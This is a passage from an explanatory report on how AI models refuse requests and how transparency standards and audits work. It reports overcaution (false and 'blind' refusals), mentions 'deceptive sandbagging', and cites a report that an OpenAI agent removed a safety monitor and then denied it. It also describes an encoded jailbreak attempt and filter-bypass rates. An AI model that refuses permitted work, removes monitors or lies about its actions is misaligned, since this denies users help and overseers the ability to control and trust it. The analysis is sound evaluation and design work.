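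None of the five strategies was a partial answer that stated what it left out, so the study can't show how much of the advantage such an answer would keep. The software company could find out with a simple test. It could show two groups the same partial answer, adding one sentence for the second group, such as "I've left out the steps for getting past the lock". Both groups would then rate the answer and say whether anything was missing and what they would do next. If the sentence lowers satisfaction slightly but many more people know to look elsewhere, the company should keep it.

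A company that wants labelled partial answers will probably have to train for them. *Let Them Down Easy!* also found that nine language models rarely used partial compliance without prompting, and that six reward models, which score answers during training, undervalued it.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* also cites a 2026 result from Tang and colleagues, who found that in mental health support, people can experience refusal as part of a relationship that unfolds over a conversation. Testing single messages would miss this. Someone who has talked to the assistant about her grief for half an hour will probably take "I can't help with that" differently from someone who has just opened the page.

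Pattison and colleagues described "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. Giving an honest reason for the refusal would not fix this, since the fault is in the policy or the training, but it would let the user see the fault and dispute the rule itself instead of just its application to her.

### Safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained the models in ChatGPT to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argued that this works well for openly malicious requests but is brittle when the intent is unclear. The approach works particularly badly for dual-use subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, where a general answer may be safe when a detailed one is not.

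OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person might be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives. If the model can only comply fully or refuse, it has to guess the person's purpose.

Safe-completion training scores the model's answer instead. The model loses reward for content that breaks the safety policy, and loses more for serious breaches. Among safe answers, helpful ones earn more reward, and an informative refusal with a good alternative can count as helpful. OpenAI introduced the method with GPT-5 in August 2025 and reported that it improved safety and helpfulness compared with refusal training, especially on dual-use subjects.

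The change also makes it easier to word refusals honestly. The system can say that it left out a detail because the detail would be dangerous in anyone's hands, and this offends nobody. When it refuses because it judged the user's intent to be bad, a polite message has to hide the true reason, since stating it would accuse the user.

### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec made this approach a rule. When part of an answer is off limits, the model should typically explain briefly why it can't answer fully, then give as much safe help as it can. When a user states an illicit purpose, the model should simply refuse. It should not preach in either case.

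OpenAI's examples concern tone as much as content. If someone asks for racist jokes, the assistant in the approved reply declines, says it doesn't write content that insults people over race or ethnicity, and offers other jokes. In a disapproved reply, it tells the user that it's important to treat everyone with kindness. Both replies include a reason, but in the second the assistant lectures the user on how to behave instead of describing what it does itself. OpenAI also disapproves of assuming the worst about users. A user who wants content that makes a competitor look bad hasn't asked for lies, so in the approved reply the assistant offers to highlight the strengths of the user's own product.

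The 2025 Spec also contains a broader rule that the model should refuse only when its chain of command requires it. The chain of command determines whose instructions prevail when OpenAI, a developer and a user disagree. OpenAI gave the rule on when to refuse its highest level of authority, but made the advice on explaining refusals a "guideline", the weakest level, which context alone can override. A developer building an app on the model could therefore ask it to refuse without giving reasons.

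OpenAI replaced that edition on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the new text as organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A truthful account of what the model does should cover its refusals, though this is also an inference.

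OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance in the update. The 2025 advice on refusals was among the style rules, so anyone who has copied it into a policy should check it against the new edition. The general approach seems to have changed little. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compared the two texts and found the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The model should ask for clarification or offer safer alternatives when a request is ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

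Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases. This matters for refusals because nearly all false refusals occur in cases that are difficult, at least for the system refusing.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) takes a slightly different position. Mowshowitz quotes the main passage in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. If Claude helps with a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it falls short, rather than "deceptively sandbagging" by passing off a deliberately poor answer as its best. If Claude declines all or part of a task, it should be open about not helping, but it may keep its reasons to itself. Anthropic compares this stance to that of a conscientious objector.

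A business that builds on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses, but the constitution still has Claude tell users what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

OpenAI's 2025 rule called for a short reason by default, while Anthropic requires the model to be open about declining but treats the reason as optional. Anthropic's rule is easier to follow honestly, because a model that must always give a reason will give one even when it has no access to the real cause. But a user who is told only "I'm not helping with this part" can't correct a misunderstanding, so the software company should treat Anthropic's rule as a minimum and usually give a reason as well.

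Published rules are also weak evidence of behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec.

### How often systems refuse by mistake

Researchers measure false refusals in two ways, and the results differ enormously.

One way to test for unnecessary refusals is to write harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023) contains 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused about 6%. These models are old, so the figures are mainly useful for showing how much two systems of the same period can differ.

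The second way is to count refusals in ordinary traffic, where few requests look dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a filter, aimed mainly at weapons of mass destruction, that reduced the success rate of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. It raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic for the next version.

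A company shouldn't compare the refusal rate in its own traffic with someone else's score on a test like XSTest, because a system could refuse a third of the test's harmless questions that sound dangerous and still refuse fewer than one in a hundred ordinary requests.

### One million requests

A filter with a low error rate can still be wrong in most of its refusals. Suppose the chat assistant receives 1,000,000 requests, of which the company's policy disallows 2,000. The filter catches 95% of the disallowed requests and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the rest.

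| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Permitted | 4,990 | 993,010 | 998,000 |
| Total | 6,890 | 993,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 6,890 refusals, 4,990 (72%) are false. The filter wrongly refuses only one permitted request in 200, but permitted requests outnumber disallowed ones by 499 to 1.

Catching more of the disallowed requests hardly changes this. At a catch rate of 99%, the filter makes 1,980 correct refusals and the false share is still 72%. The false refusal rate matters much more:

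| Permitted requests wrongly refused | False refusals | Share of refusals that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4,990 | 72% |
| 0.38% | 3,792 | 67% |
| 0.19% | 1,896 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 499 | 21% |

The second and last rows borrow Anthropic's two figures, although its filters covered a narrower range of requests than this one.

The share of refusals that are false also depends on the subject. Suppose 100,000 of the requests are about tax and only 20 of those are disallowed. The filter refuses 19 of the 20 and about 500 of the others, so 96% of its refusals about tax are false. Suppose a riskier subject gets 10,000 requests, of which 1,000 are disallowed. The filter correctly refuses 950 of those and wrongly refuses 45 of the others, so fewer than 5% of its refusals on that subject are false. The company could reasonably use different wording for the two subjects.

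A second check helps more than tuning the filter. Suppose a slower, more careful model reviews the 6,890 refused requests before the user sees anything, and clears 80% of the permitted ones and 5% of the disallowed ones. That leaves 998 false refusals and 1,805 correct ones, so the share of refusals that are false drops to 36%. The company pays for the slower model on fewer than 1% of requests, but 95 more disallowed requests get through, on top of the original 100. This tradeoff is clearly worthwhile for recipes and tax forms, but it may not be for the most dangerous subjects.

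### Wording and appeal

With the original filter, nearly three in four people who read a refusal did nothing wrong, so the message should not accuse them. It should use wording that is true for every reader, such as "An automatic check stopped this answer," rather than "I can't help with illegal activity," which would be false and offensive for most of them. It should also tell users that the check makes mistakes, since a user who assumes it is reliable will give up.

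These numbers also strongly support adding a review button. If a tenth of the people refused ask for a review, the company will receive 689 review requests for every million original requests. At three minutes each, the reviews will take about 34 hours, which a company of any size can manage. If people with permitted and disallowed requests ask for reviews at the same rate, 499 of the reviews will involve permitted requests that were wrongly refused.

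Reviewers would then see only a tenth of the false refusals, and that tenth may be unrepresentative because confident users are more likely to complain. The company should therefore also check a random sample of refusals. In a sample of 400, it would expect to find about 290 false ones, enough to see which rules cause them.

Sampling answered requests is a poor way to measure how many disallowed ones the system missed. Only 100 of the 993,110 answered requests are disallowed, about one in 10,000, so someone who read 1,000 answers would probably find none. The company has to estimate its catch rate from test requests that it writes itself. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the quality of the tests, which is a reason to treat the 95% catch rate as less certain than the 0.5% refusal rate for allowed requests.

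Human review takes hours or days, but most people want their recipe right away. For subjects where a mistake can't do much damage, the button could start the second automatic check immediately and send the request to a person only if that check also refuses.

### Specific reasons and the risk of misuse

Honest users need specific reasons for a refusal, much as declined loan applicants do, so that they can correct a misreading, find another way to get what they want, or object to a bad rule. People trying to get round the safeguards can use the same reasons to work out what to change. They can also send many slightly different requests and infer from the replies what will be refused, much as a competitor could rebuild the lender's points table from its "what if" calculator.

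A company can explain a refusal without helping attackers much if it separates the rule from the detector. It has usually already published the rule, such as "no instructions for bypassing locks", so citing it in a refusal gives an attacker almost nothing. The message should state that rule and, where it helps, the fact the rule depends on. The detector is whatever set off the refusal, such as a phrase, a pattern across several messages or a score above a threshold. Its details would be very useful to attackers and honest users rarely need them, so they should go into the log for engineers and reviewers.

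OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* contains an example in which withholding the details of the model's reasoning is clearly right. A user wanted advice on untraceable payments for an adult website, to avoid police attention. He encoded the request and added instructions meant to make the model comply. In its written reasoning, the model decoded the message, recognised the trick and went through the relevant safety policies. It answered the user with a single sentence declining to comply. A fuller answer might have told him which part of the disguise had failed.

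The reasons for that refusal existed in readable form, so the company could keep them on record even if its message to the user didn't include them.

Honest recipients of a refusal outnumber the others by 4,990 to 1,900, which favours giving specific reasons. But on a very dangerous subject, one successful misuse could do more damage than thousands of unhelpful messages, so the count isn't enough there. A workable policy is to give the rule and the relevant fact by default, but to name only the category for a short list of subjects where misuse could cause severe harm. The company should write down why each subject is on the list, or people will add subjects whenever they find an explanation awkward to write.

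### When the stated reason is not the real one

A refusal without a reason leaves the user uninformed, but a specific but wrong reason can mislead her. Chat assistants easily give wrong reasons because one component often refuses the request and another writes the message.

Suppose a user asks what penalty she faces for filing late, and mentions that she isn't trying to evade tax. A filter matches the request to its rule on tax evasion and blocks the answer. The language model receives only the signal "blocked" and writes that it can't give personal tax advice, which sounds reasonable and may even resemble a sentence in the terms of use. She removes her personal details and asks the same question in general terms, but keeps the remark about evasion, so the filter blocks the answer again.

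The message was a justification at best, like the lender's letter about four months in a job, and it left out the one useful piece of information, which was that the check had matched her request to the rule on tax evasion. If the assistant had told her this, she could have seen the misunderstanding at once.

The remedy is mostly engineering. The filter should pass on the number of the rule it applied, and the system should show the user a message written for that rule. If no rule number arrives, the system should tell the user that the reason is unknown. Engineers should also log the rule, the filter's version and the message shown, so that a reviewer can compare them.

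Refusals that come from the language model's training are harder to explain, because there is no filter score to report. The model's written reasoning may cite a policy, as in OpenAI's example, but it can omit what influenced the answer. Models can also give false accounts of their conduct. Constantin notes that, a week before the new Spec, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. For these refusals, naming the category is safer than giving a detailed causal explanation.

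Engineers can test the reason an assistant gives for a refusal by removing the supposed cause and sending the request again. For example, if the assistant says it refused because the request contained personal details, they delete those details. If it still refuses, the details don't fully explain the refusal and probably weren't the real reason. Engineers can run this test on a few hundred logged refusals a month and report how often removing the stated cause ends the refusal.

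### Sample messages

The messages below are for the software company's assistant. Every refusal under the company's policy would also include a review button, even when the user seems to have stated a bad purpose, because the system may have misinterpreted her request.

| Situation | Message |
|---|---|
| Competence: unreadable photo | "I can't read boxes 4 to 9 in this photo. Could you take it again in better light, or type in the figures?" |
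| Competence: web search has failed | "My web search isn't working, and these tax rules changed recently, so I can't recommend a form reliably. The tax authority's website lists the current ones." |
| Policy: partial help | "I've left out the steps for getting past the lock, because I can't tell whose phone it is. The manufacturer may be able to help relatives of an owner who has died." |
| Policy: stated illicit purpose | "I can't help with getting into someone else's phone." |
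| Policy: a business customer's restriction | "On this page I only answer payroll questions." |
| Law: copyright | "I can't give you the whole novel because it's still in copyright. I can summarise it or discuss a chapter with you." |
| Filter: rule known | "An automatic check matched your question to our rule on tax evasion. The check is often wrong. If it misread you, try rewording the question or ask for a review." |
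| Filter: rule unknown | "An automatic check stopped this answer, and I can't see why. You can ask for a review. Your reference is 52907." |
| Rerouting | "A different model is answering this question because it concerns medicine. It gives general information only." |

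## Judging conformity and its effect on practice

The sample messages in section 9 show what the software company wants its assistant to tell people. A customer also needs to know whether the assistant does so, but usually can't look inside the product. Instead, the customer often gets a certificate or a statement that the company follows a framework.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

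The certificate attests that an organisation's AI management system meets the standard within a stated scope. Certification bodies, not ISO, issue it, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In Britain, UKAS gave its first accreditation for this standard to BSI, a large certifier. BSI (2026) announced in March that it also had accreditation from the American and Dutch bodies.

Accreditation is optional, so a company can buy a certificate from a certifier that no accreditation body has checked. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) quotes the head of Canada's first accredited certifier warning against cheap offers of this kind. That executive has a commercial interest in the warning, but a buyer should still look for the accreditation body's name on the certificate.

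ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO (2025) published in July 2025, adds rules for certifiers that audit AI management systems. The American accreditation body lists it among its requirements in ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*. An Indian checklist, NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), sets out its clauses alongside the general rules for certifiers:

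- A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits.
- Auditors need at least four years' work in IT or data protection and at least one year with AI systems.
- The people who decide on the certificate must not have carried out the audit.
- After certification, auditors return at least once a calendar year, and the whole cycle restarts after three years.

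An audit team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. During a transition period of up to two years after 2025, three information security audits can count instead, so some current team leaders may know much more about information security than about explainability.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors review the documented design of the management system. In stage 2, they check that the system works and that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

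A certified organisation can run an opaque system because auditors check it against requirements it sets itself. If a lender's policy lets a manager accept opacity after a risk assessment, the auditors check that the assessment was sound and that the manager signed. They also have to determine whether the lender achieved its objectives, but this covers whether decline letters give true reasons only if the lender made that an objective.

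Auditors might not see the model either. According to NABCB, the certifier asks the client before the audit whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. The certifier then decides whether it can audit adequately without that information, and must postpone the audit if it can't.

Each certificate must state that it does not authorise labelling products, so calling a product "our certified chat assistant" would misuse the certificate. Product certification falls under a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065, although a product scheme can reuse the management system certificate to avoid testing the same thing twice.

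### Who holds one, and for what

Several large AI developers have certificates. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 covering Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Anthropic followed in January 2025 with a certificate from Schellman, an accredited American certifier, for its AI management system. IBM announced one later that year for the management system behind its Granite models.

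A certificate's scope matters most for a service like Bedrock, which offers models from many companies. Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages the service, so a customer can't infer from it how another company trained its model.

Anyone can ask a certifier whether a certificate is still valid and what it covers. The certificate gives the version of the statement of applicability. Buyers can get the statement itself only from the organisation, and they should ask for it because two certified lenders may have excluded quite different controls.

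### A claim to follow NIST's framework

Nobody certifies that an organisation follows the AI RMF, and consultants who issue letters of "alignment" do so outside any accredited scheme. A company that claims alignment may have worked through every outcome in the framework with evidence, or it may only have sent a few managers to a workshop.

The lender's NIST file from section 2 is still useful. It contains a sample of wrong debt figures, a tolerance and the results of appeals, so a customer who reads it learns more about the credit model than they would from a certificate. But the customer has to read it, because the claim "we follow the AI RMF" gives almost no information without the version, the outcomes chosen and the evidence for each.

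### Auditing one claim about explanations

Suppose a lender claims that every decline letter gives the principal reasons for the decision and the figures the model used. An auditor can check that claim against five kinds of evidence, but any of them can look complete without proving the claim.

| Evidence | What the auditor wants | How it can be empty |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A sentence that a letter could fail, with an owner and a date | "Explanations shall be meaningful", signed and numbered |
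| Design decision | The alternatives, the reason for the choice and who made it | Someone wrote the record after release, and nobody tried the alternatives |
| Test result | A test of this requirement on the version now in use | Every letter passes, because the test checks only that a reason is present |
| Sample of real explanations | Letters that the auditor selects and recalculates | The lender supplies twenty tidy letters |
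| Complaint record | Disputes linked to decisions and to later changes | No complaints, because the letter gives no address |

An easy first check is to compare the dates of the requirement and the design. If the requirement is newer, the lender probably described what it had already built. Another is to check the version number on the test report, since a perfect result for last year's model is weak evidence about the current one.

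Drawing the sample takes the most care. The auditor should draw it from the log of decisions rather than the folder of letters, which omits applicants who never received one. She then recalculates each score from the stored inputs and compares the deductions with the letter. If she finds no faults in 60 letters, the true fault rate could still plausibly be as high as 5%, because at that rate about one sample in twenty would contain no faults (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 20,000 declines a year, that is up to 1,000 faulty letters. To lower the limit to 1%, she needs about 300 letters without a fault.

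Recalculation also can't detect a wrong input, such as a loan the applicant has already repaid, so the auditor has to compare some of the figures with outside documents. Staff found 12 wrong debt figures in 400 files (section 2). At that rate, she should expect about two in 60 files, and she should ask questions if the lender's own checks never find any.

An assessor can best review complaints by picking an upheld dispute and tracing it back through the letter, the log entry and the test to the requirement. If the record contains nine upheld disputes, all caused by the same data supplier, and nobody has changed anything, the lender has answered complaints promptly but has not learned from them. Nine would also be suspiciously few, because the lender expected about a hundred successful appeals in the first six months.

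The same sequence supports only narrower claims about the chat assistant. An auditor can compare the rule number a filter logged with the message the user saw. If a refusal came from the model's training, however, she can't recalculate the reason, so she has to test the stated cause by removing it, as in section 9.

A certification audit may not be this detailed. The auditors have a limited number of days to cover the whole management system, and their report must state that they worked from a sample. NABCB's checklist requires the team to be able to trace signs of serious harm to the part of the system responsible, but a buyer who cares about one particular claim should pay for a separate check of it or write one into the contract.

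### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
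| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, averaging 9 out of 34 points.

The 17-point drop overstates how much companies changed. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary of its index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), four companies were new, and they scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half the fall. The index team also replaced 55 of the indicators, changed 36 and kept only 9, and these changes often made the indicators stricter. Only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, so researchers had to gather more of the information from public documents.

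Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index is good evidence about public disclosure but poor evidence about explainability, because a company could score highly without being able to give a true reason for any single answer its model produces. It also doesn't isolate the effect of standards. Of the three certificate holders above, IBM came first, while Anthropic and Amazon were in a middle group that averaged 36. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they do show that certification doesn't guarantee openness to the public. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, but they may have been more open to begin with. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the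 Decline* attributes the results mainly to how much each company prioritises transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry.

### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 offers a rare chance to see how companies respond when transparency is compulsory. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to help choose candidates has needed an independent bias audit from the past year, a public summary of the audit and notices to candidates. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

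The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 20% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.67. The employer must publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum for it.

Few employers published audit reports or notices to candidates. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that Groves and colleagues found only nineteen audits from the first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

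The missing reports don't establish that about 95% of these employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer judges whether its tool does. A missing report could mean a violation, a tool outside the law, or no tool at all. Some employers may have dropped a tool to avoid the audit, and that large change in practice would appear in the count only as a missing report.

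Official checks also had trouble identifying non-compliance. New York City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one case, but the State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that its auditors had found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

The published audits also vary in what they mean. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data reliability and the range of demographic groups among the problems their audit firm faced. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) proposes checking a company's governance and risk assessment before trusting its bias figures, which is close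 to combining a management system audit with a product test.

The law concerns bias in hiring, so it can't show whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes credit letters clearer. But it suggests that a duty to publish achieves little when companies decide for themselves whether it applies and the penalty is small. Companies also decide for themselves whether to follow voluntary standards, and there is no penalty if they don't. One advantage of these standards is that a company wants customers to see its certificate, while it has no wish to show them a poor impact ratio.

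### What practitioners report

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the New York audits, and their findings may help explain why so little changes. Auditors struggled to get data from the companies they audited, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt et al., 2020) draws on interviews with about fifty people from some thirty organisations. It found that most explanation methods in use served engineers debugging a model, and few reached the people affected by its decisions. The study predates the AI-specific standards discussed here, so it provides a baseline but can't measure their effect. It is still useful to auditors, who should expect an organisation to have plenty of charts for engineers and should ask what explanation the applicant receives.

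These interviews cannot establish how common a practice is, and people who agree to talk about transparency may take it more seriously than most. Comparing similar products before and after certification would provide much better evidence, but such studies seem to be missing.

### Criticisms and replies

Words like "appropriate" and "meaningful" let very different products pass. Even technical terms can be ambiguous. CADE reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology told NIST that "robustness" might mean resistance to manipulation or steady performance across tests. Defenders say that a standard for every kind of AI has to be broad. Sartoretto describes ISO/IEC 42001 as intentionally general and recommends pairing it in higher-risk settings with a sector scheme that adds testable criteria, as forestry and food safety schemes do. That is a good answer where such a scheme exists. Where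 none exists, the lender has to make its own requirements precise, and it has an interest in keeping them easy to meet.

Much of the system also depends on companies assessing themselves, including claims about NIST's framework and many IEEE 7001 scores. Self-assessment is cheap, and a small firm that can't afford an auditor may otherwise do nothing. Certification uses an outside auditor, but the client chooses and pays that auditor. This conflict of interest remains even though the ban on consulting removes another.

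ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006, so a declined loan applicant would have to pay to learn what her lender's certifier must check. Standards bodies say that sales fund their work and make them less dependent on sponsors. NIST, which is publicly funded, provides its framework for free. The standards bodies' argument is weakest when a standard has legal effect. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in access to certain harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

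Companies also have more people to send to committees than consumer groups do. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that about 55% of the members of the European AI committee, JTC 21, came from companies or consultancies. Engineers know which requirements they can build, and national bodies, rather than individual firms, vote on the result. But national bodies can only vote on the draft they get, and people who didn't help write it have little say in whether a provision is a requirement ("shall") or a recommendation ("should"). The EU ombudswoman's call for a more open process, mentioned in section 3, addresses part of this problem.

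Organisations may also write explanations for the auditor rather than for the people affected. Certifiers can visit at short notice or unannounced, for instance after a complaint, which makes it harder to stage evidence. Judging the letters that applicants received is a better defence, because the lender then can't improve its evidence without improving the letters. Even so, a lender that knows the auditor recalculates deductions may perfect those and neglect the wording.

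There is still a good case for flexible process standards. A 2021 standard that required every system to list the inputs that most influenced each decision would have suited credit models but been nearly useless for the chat assistants that arrived a year later. A process standard requires the organisation to choose a method, justify it and reconsider it when the technology changes. But a company that wants to do very little can usually justify that too. A law can limit this by specifying the required result for one kind of decision and leaving the method open, as Regulation B does for American credit refusals.
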